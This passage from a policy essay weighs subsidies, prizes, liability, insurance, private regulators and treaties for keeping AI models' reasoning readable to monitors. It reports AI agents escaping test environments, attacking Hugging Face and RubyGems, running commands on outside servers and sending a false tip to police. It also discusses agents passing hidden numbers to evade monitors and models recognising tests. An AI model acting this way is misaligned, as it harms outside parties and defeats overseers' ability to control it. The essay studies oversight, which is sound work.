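The Federation also suggests tax credits for businesses that adopt interpretable AI. These would increase customer demand for readability, but the government would need a way to rank models, which the Federation admits is currently difficult to define. A hospital could claim the credit for a system with convincing but untested explanations, or for one with readable reasoning that its staff never looked at.

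Prizes are better suited to funding new methods than to covering the continuing cost of keeping a model readable. Organisers could secretly plant flaws in a model and reward the team that finds the most without too many false alarms. Kratsios and Vought favour prizes for outcomes over prizes that prescribe a method, and want each federal dollar to attract at least three private dollars. But a technique that finds planted flaws may miss flaws that arise in ordinary training. A developer could also win with a readable demonstration model and then sell a quite different one.

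In an advance purchase promise, a buyer commits to buying a product before it exists. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to such a promise for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A government could similarly promise to spend $1 billion on the first models that reach stated levels of both capability and readability. It would have to test both in the same model and retest after each update, because otherwise a developer could pass with one version and deliver another.

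Even an honest supplier could meet the contract with a special version for the government and sell unreadable models to everyone else. The public would then get much less protection than it paid for, although the special version would show that a readable model of that quality is possible. Economists call a promise to buy like this an advance market commitment. Kratsios and Vought encourage agencies to consider such commitments with clearly defined criteria, but developers don't yet agree on criteria for legibility.

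### The scale of the bill

The *Financial Times* has reported that OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on computing through 2030. If keeping its models readable used 10% of that, a figure chosen only for illustration, the monitorability tax would be about $86 billion. If instead the safety researchers' guess of a tenfold gain from latent reasoning applied to the whole budget, OpenAI could do the same work for about $86 billion, and readability would cost it the other $770 billion.

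Public research budgets are mostly far smaller. The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, received more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Kratsios and Vought put total federal spending on research and development at about $200 billion a year.

| Public spending | Amount | How many times larger an $86 billion tax would be |
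|---|---|---|
| NSF's grant for NDIF | $9 million | About 9,500 |
| AI Forge | $40 million | About 2,100 |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | About 17 at most |
| All federal research and development, one year | About $200 billion | 0.4 |

For one company, $86 billion over five years is about $17 billion a year, or nearly 9% of federal research spending. A government wouldn't have to cover all of it, because the developer gets some of the benefit. Using the proportions from the five-firm example, it would have to pay about $34 billion, or $77 billion if readable models lose customers. Either sum could be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is large enough, but neither would fit into an ordinary research budget.

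Research that makes readability cheaper looks like much better value for public money. Cutting the cost of readability from 10% of OpenAI's computing budget to 9% would save about $8.6 billion. If AI Forge had a 1% chance of producing a method that did this, the expected saving would be $86 million, more than twice the programme's cost. This estimate holds only if OpenAI keeps its models readable and wouldn't have found the method without public money.

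### Would companies have paid anyway?

A company that stood to save $8.6 billion would have strong reason to fund the research itself. Public money would then replace private money, which economists call crowding out. If a government spends $10 million on research and companies cut their own spending by $6 million, total spending rises by only $4 million. In 2000, the economists Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed studies of public research funding, and about a third of the studies found that it replaced private spending. Those studies covered other industries, and AI companies don't publish enough about their interpretability budgets for anyone to test whether the same happens there.

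Public money is less likely to crowd out a company's own research if the company is inclined to abandon readable designs, since it would gain little from making them cheaper. Funders can also choose work that companies neglect. Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to do this, and DARPA says AI Forge will complement commercial research instead of duplicating it. But eight frontier companies attended the workshop that settled the programme's research challenges, and DARPA advertises the programme to companies as a way to draw on the best university talent. It may well fund some research that companies would otherwise have paid for.

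Even then, the public gets something for its money, because AI Forge expects researchers to share findings that a company could keep secret. A shortage of skilled people could be a bigger problem. If universities and companies are bidding for the same few interpretability researchers, extra money may raise salaries more than it increases research, at least until universities have trained more people.

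Subsidies for readable models can also go to firms that didn't need them. Suppose three of the five firms would keep their models readable anyway, and a subsidy of 41 persuades the other two. If the government pays all five, it spends 205 to change two decisions, or about 103 each instead of 41. The scheme is still worth having despite this waste, because the public gains 280 from each extra readable model.

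### Does the research also speed up AI?

Understanding a model can make it more capable. Sharkey and colleagues describe how interpretability could help developers find computation a model can skip, choose better training data, and transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one. Public funding for interpretability could therefore speed up AI development and reduce the time a government has to make AI safe.

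These side benefits also help persuade companies to use the tools. If an interpretability method finds bugs as well as hidden misbehaviour, a developer may adopt it without a subsidy, and thousands of engineers will improve it through ordinary use. That might justify a small increase in the speed of AI progress, but not if companies adopt the speed-ups and ignore the safety uses, which can happen when the two are easy to separate.

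Funders can reduce the danger by asking whether a method helps readable models more than unreadable ones. A cheaper way to train a model to write informative reasoning narrows the gap between them. A method for skipping layers speeds up both, so it doesn't make readability more attractive. Companies already have good reason to fund general speed-ups, so public money would also displace less private money if funders avoided them.

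### Who sets the direction

Sharkey and colleagues credit private laboratories with much of the progress in interpretability research, but warn that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. A company that controls access to its models can also decide which questions outsiders can study. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that interpretability could concentrate knowledge of models among the powerful organisations that own them, and that these organisations could exaggerate small advances to justify continued use of the models.

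In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, meaning that people could now see the logic behind AI models. Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false and say the firm used modest progress to lobby against regulation. A public grant could produce the same kind of progress, which firms could then use to make similar claims.

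Public funding gives researchers some independence from companies, but governments have their own priorities. AI Forge seeks tools that help military and intelligence staff trust and control the AI systems they use. Many of those tools would be useful elsewhere, but researchers in a programme designed for such staff have less reason to study what outside auditors or the public need to know.

Funders can make exaggeration harder by requiring researchers to compare their tools with simpler methods that don't involve looking inside the model, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* recommends. If an interpretability tool finds 70% of planted flaws and ordinary testing finds 68%, reporting only the 70% would make the tool seem more useful than it is.

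## Can rules, purchasing, liability or treaties close the gap?

A government can also change what developers do without paying them. It can require readable models by law, refuse to buy unreadable ones, or make developers pay for the damage their models cause. An IAPS report on policy options groups the choices into voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. Which of these a country needs depends on how the monitorability tax compares with what society gains from monitorable models.

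If the tax on keeping models readable is small, companies could agree among themselves to accept it. If it is larger, a government would have to require or reward readability. If developers might then move abroad or lose business to foreign rivals, several governments would have to act together.

The five-firm example shows roughly when firms would accept a joint agreement. If a readable model costs between 60 and 120, all five gain from one. If it costs 300, each firm would lose 180 even if all the others complied, so none would sign. At that cost, a law binding all five would leave them 900 worse off in total, but the public would gain 1,400.

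Nobody knows how high the real cost is, so IAPS recommends steps that would be useful whether it is high or low. It says developers should publish tests of monitorability, and governments should prepare ways to check compliance. It also says outside researchers should work on monitoring the next generation of architectures, in case attempts to preserve the present ones fail.

### What each measure changes

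Firms supply too little legibility because other people bear most of the harm and because a firm that pays for legibility can lose business to rivals. Rules, purchasing, liability and treaties each affect these causes differently.

| Measure | How it works | Does the developer bear the harm to others? | Does it remove the competitive penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Every covered model has to reach a set level of readability | No | Yes, among the firms it covers |
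| Compulsory reporting | Developers have to tell a regulator or the public how readable their models are | No, it only informs others | No |
| Purchasing conditions | Government agencies buy only readable models | No | Partly, for firms that want the contracts |
| Liability | Developers compensate the people their models harm | Yes, up to what they can pay | Partly, because careless rivals also pay |
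| Compulsory insurance | Developers have to buy cover for the damage they might do | Partly, through premiums | Yes, if every competitor faces the same conditions |
| Licensed private regulators | Developers have to hire a regulator that the government has approved | No | Yes, if the regulators are equally strict |

### A legal minimum

A law could limit a model's design, for example by capping opaque serial depth, the measure of unwritten computation that Redwood Research wants companies to report. An inspector could check compliance from the source code, but better training could make a model harder to monitor even if it complied.

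Alternatively, the law could set a pass mark, for example by requiring a monitor that reads the model's reasoning to score at least 0.7 on OpenAI's G-mean² measure. Developers could then look for the cheapest way to pass, but a pass mark, like a subsidy, would need safeguards against models that recognise the test. It also gives developers no reason to exceed the minimum, so one whose model scores 0.9 could let the score fall to 0.7.

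Any such law should cover how agents communicate as well as how they reason. Redwood Research warns that some architectures could let agents send one another internal numbers instead of text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages in words, which let investigators work out what they had planned. The law would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, because the research model behind that attack was never on sale.

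Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* points out that the EU's AI Act requires humans to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, though this duty has yet to take effect. The wording doesn't clearly require readable reasoning, because a company could argue that staff who watch only a system's actions are overseeing it effectively. The article also warns that businesses are deploying agents faster than anyone is building the infrastructure to monitor them.

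### Reporting and keeping records

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability voluntarily. Constantin explains that developers who sign the EU's code of practice file this information with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The filing gives the office a reason to examine the fall in Astra's monitorability, but doesn't by itself oblige the developer to reverse it. Signing the code is also voluntary, although it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act.

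A law could go further and require companies to disclose the indicators that Davies and Bearman want them to disclose voluntarily. This would also make a pledge between companies easier to keep.

American state laws focus on accidents. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Investigators were able to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI still had the transcripts. A company that deleted its models' reasoning after a week could report an incident on time without anyone being able to explain it. Keeping the reasoning for a year would cost little more than storage, since the model has already written it.

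### Government purchasing

A government could refuse to buy any AI system below a set level of monitorability. This would make monitorability more profitable for companies that want the government's business, and the government would have spent most of the money anyway.

Suppose government contracts bring in 150 a year in profit, shared equally among the firms whose models qualify. In the five-firm example, a readable model costs its developer a net 40. Three firms could qualify and receive 50 each. A fourth would reduce each share to 37.5, below the net cost, so the other two would stay out. If readable models also lose customers, the net cost rises to 90 and only one firm would qualify.

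These figures assume that the firm makes all its models readable. If the condition applied only to what the government buys, suppliers could meet it with a special version, as they could with an advance purchase promise. A condition covering all of a supplier's models would protect more people but make the contracts less attractive.

### Liability

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They cite several incidents from 2026 besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

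The false tip shows why the reasoning behind an action matters. Criminal liability generally requires a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act, as Just Security explains, so a person who misinforms the police by honest mistake has usually committed no crime. A court can't convict an AI agent, but investigators would still want to know whether the agent was mistaken, thought it was in a simulation, or meant to deceive. A log of its actions could look the same in each case. This will matter more as agents take on more work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that agents will become increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if people did them, and argues that developers should design agents to obey the law.

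Developers would have a direct reason to prevent harm from their models if they had to compensate the people harmed. Suppose extra monitoring costs $500 million a year and brings the developer $200 million in everyday benefits. It also removes a one-in-200 yearly chance of an accident that would do $80 billion of damage to outsiders. The developer won't buy the monitoring if it isn't liable for that damage, but full liability would save it another $400 million a year on average, making the monitoring worth buying.

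Liability does less to prevent the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof."

Liability can even discourage readability, because a readable model leaves evidence. Suppose victims have to prove that the developer was careless, and they succeed 80% of the time with a record of the model's reasoning but only 20% of the time without one. Suppose also that readability halves the number of accidents. For every $100 of damage an unreadable model does, its developer expects to pay $20. A readable model would do only $50 of damage, but the developer would expect to pay $40, so it is better off with the more dangerous model.

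Courts could correct this by presuming that a developer was careless if it can't produce a readable record. The law could also make developers pay for harm their models cause, whether or not they were careless. Under that rule, the developer in the example would pay 100 with an unreadable model and 50 with a readable one, as long as victims could prove that the model caused the harm.

### Compulsory insurance

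Insurance can make a company pay towards a disaster before it happens. A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure itself against losses it would never have to cover, so a government would have to require insurance. The insurer can then charge a careful company less, or refuse to cover one that doesn't monitor its models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites evidence from environmental liability that requiring insurance can improve outcomes.

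Insurance also creates moral hazard: a company takes less care when somebody else will cover its losses. Requiring insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, much as OpenAI's agents did the following year.

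Lower premiums alone probably wouldn't persuade a developer to keep its models readable. Trout treats $20 billion as the upper limit of what commercial insurers could cover. If monitoring removed a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a claim that size, the fair premium would fall by $20 million, which would offset little of a $500 million monitoring bill. To have much effect, the insurer would have to make monitoring a condition of cover.

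Trout also claims that compulsory insurance could raise the industry's profits as well as general welfare, because AI companies share a reputation. In 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and the backlash hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Plant owners realised that any one of them could ruin the others, so they set up a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders, and an institute to inspect plants. An operator has to belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections affect its premium. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

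Suppose a disaster at any one of five AI developers would cost each of them $80 billion in lost business. Each developer can remove a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing such a disaster by spending $300 million a year, net of everyday benefits. Acting alone, a developer would save only $80 million a year on average, so it doesn't spend the money. If the insurer requires all five to spend it, each saves an average of $400 million because all five risks are removed, and profits rise. If a disaster would cost each firm less than $60 billion, the requirement would reduce profits, though it might still be worthwhile for the public.

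Trout's claim also depends on the type of insurer. An ordinary insurer cares about the claims it must pay, but the owners of a mutual also care about the industry's reputation. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few major developers. Such an insurer could also fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone because its rivals would share the benefits. Trout would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

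The nuclear example offers only partial support. The accident happened even though operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer, and the industry created the institute and the mutual only afterwards. Federal regulators could also revoke a plant's licence, so the industry was never relying on insurance alone. And a mutual of AI developers might decide that better sandboxes would protect it more cheaply than readable models. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.)

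### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want governments to set the results that regulation should achieve and let private companies work out how to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire a private regulator that the government had licensed and would continue to audit. Hadfield and Clark think governments struggle to write technical rules for AI quickly enough, but that leaving the rules to industry would let companies make choices that should belong to the public. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system could regulate.)

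A government might require monitors to catch 90% of the sabotage planted in secret tests. One regulator might meet the target by having developers train their models to write informative reasoning, and another by inspecting activations. Competition among regulators would encourage them to find cheaper methods. If this cut the cost of a readable model from 130 to 110, each firm in the five-firm example would go from losing 10 under the requirement to gaining 10.

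Competition among private regulators could also lower standards, because developers would prefer regulators that required little of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on government rules to keep private regulators honest.

To enforce those rules, the government needs a result it can measure. It can count the fraudulent payments a bank approves, which is one of Hadfield and Clark's examples. It can't judge a regulator by the number of AI catastrophes, because an adequate regulator and a bad one could both go years without any. It would have to measure readability directly, and developers don't yet agree on a test.

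### Explanations that leave customers worse off

Some laws already require companies to explain automated decisions. In the United States, credit agencies have to list the main factors that lowered a person's score. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to ask for an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which such rules can backfire.

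The model has two competing firms, such as lenders that use AI to decide who gets a loan. One offers a higher-quality product than the other, and they explain their decisions by different methods. Customers differ in how much they value quality and explanations. The firms first decide how much to explain, then set their quality and finally their prices. Raising quality costs money, but explanation methods are free, and nobody can use an explanation to copy or attack the AI.

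In this model, requiring some explanation often makes society better off, but requiring full explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. An optional scheme sometimes works as well as a compulsory one. When firms can choose whether to offer explanations, they can appeal to different customers and avoid a price war.

The assumptions about free explanations and copying favour explanation rules, so exaggerated costs can't explain the result. But the model leaves out harm to people who are neither firms nor customers, and that harm is the main reason for a legal minimum on legibility. The model also concerns explanations given to customers, whereas a law could give safety monitors and approved evaluators access to an AI model's reasoning and still let a lender decide how much of it to show borrowers.

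### A more sudden switch later

Holding back latent reasoning now could make its eventual arrival more dangerous. One of the IAPS researchers worries that companies might keep their models readable for a few years, then abandon the agreement all at once and apply large amounts of computing power to designs they had avoided.

Suppose latent reasoning is ten times as efficient. If companies adopted it gradually over five years, efficiency would rise by about 58% a year, and overseers would have time to adapt. If they instead held back for five years and then switched together, most of the gain could arrive in a single generation of models.

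The danger of a large jump is greatest when the monitorability tax is large, because a small gain in efficiency can't produce one. A large tax also makes an agreement more likely to collapse. But a delay gives people more time to study how AI systems reason and to use them for safety research they wouldn't trust to an unreadable model. The researcher is undecided but guesses that readable reasoning is still worth preserving.

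A government could reduce the danger by relaxing its limits in stages, raising the cap on opaque serial depth a little each year as long as monitors were keeping up. It could also allow small experiments with latent reasoning so researchers could learn to monitor it. But those experiments would also teach companies how to build such models, so they could switch faster if the limits collapsed.

### Developers abroad

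A national law can cover foreign models sold in the country, but it has little control over what foreign developers train and use at home. It may also put the country's own developers at a disadvantage abroad, where they compete with unreadable models. Those developers can't withdraw from a law as they could from a pact, but they can lobby for its repeal.

An opinion piece in Business Day, a South African newspaper, suggests why the United States may hesitate to protect readable reasoning. Looping could improve models without extra computing power, which is tempting when data centres are politically unpopular and China is building bigger ones. Another obstacle is that the United States and China have each doubted that the other would keep its word. But the article argues that both have an interest in preventing AI systems that neither could control.

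Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Neither step is close to an agreement on how models may reason.

Even an agreement to exchange warnings would depend on what each country expects from a lead in AI. War on the Rocks considers a treaty requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Both might accept this if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. A country that thought it could gain a permanent lead would have little reason to show its rival how close it was.

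### Checking compliance

Inspectors can monitor computing power fairly easily, because data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Special hardware could also confirm how a company used its chips without revealing details of its training. But the amount of computing doesn't show whether a model is readable. A looped model and an ordinary one can use the same chips for the same number of hours, so inspectors would have to learn something about the model's design.

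The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. One scheme would put single-purpose verification hardware in each data centre. The countries would also build a data centre that they had all verified, where they could run computations without exposing one another's secrets.

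Such a system could be adapted to check legibility. The hardware would record digital fingerprints of the model's code and of many small pieces of its computation. Inspectors would choose some pieces at random and rerun them in the shared data centre. If the results matched the fingerprints, the developer had probably used the code it declared. A program would then calculate the model's opaque serial depth and report to the inspectors only whether it was within the limit.

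The inspectors could check just a sample. If a developer used undeclared code for 1% of the pieces, rerunning 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of catching it. They could also use the shared data centre to test how well monitors can read the model on tasks the developer hasn't seen. Neither check would help with a data centre the inspectors didn't know about.

Every extra check could also reveal more than inspectors need to know. War on the Rocks says better AI analysis would help inspectors detect cheating but also infer secrets from the same records. If countries limit what inspectors can see, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use it to demand more inspections. Governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept.

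Countries can start building tools to check compliance before they have a treaty. IAPS proposes measures that would work for company agreements, domestic laws and international agreements. A country that learned to enforce its own law would therefore already have some of the tools it needed to check a foreign developer.
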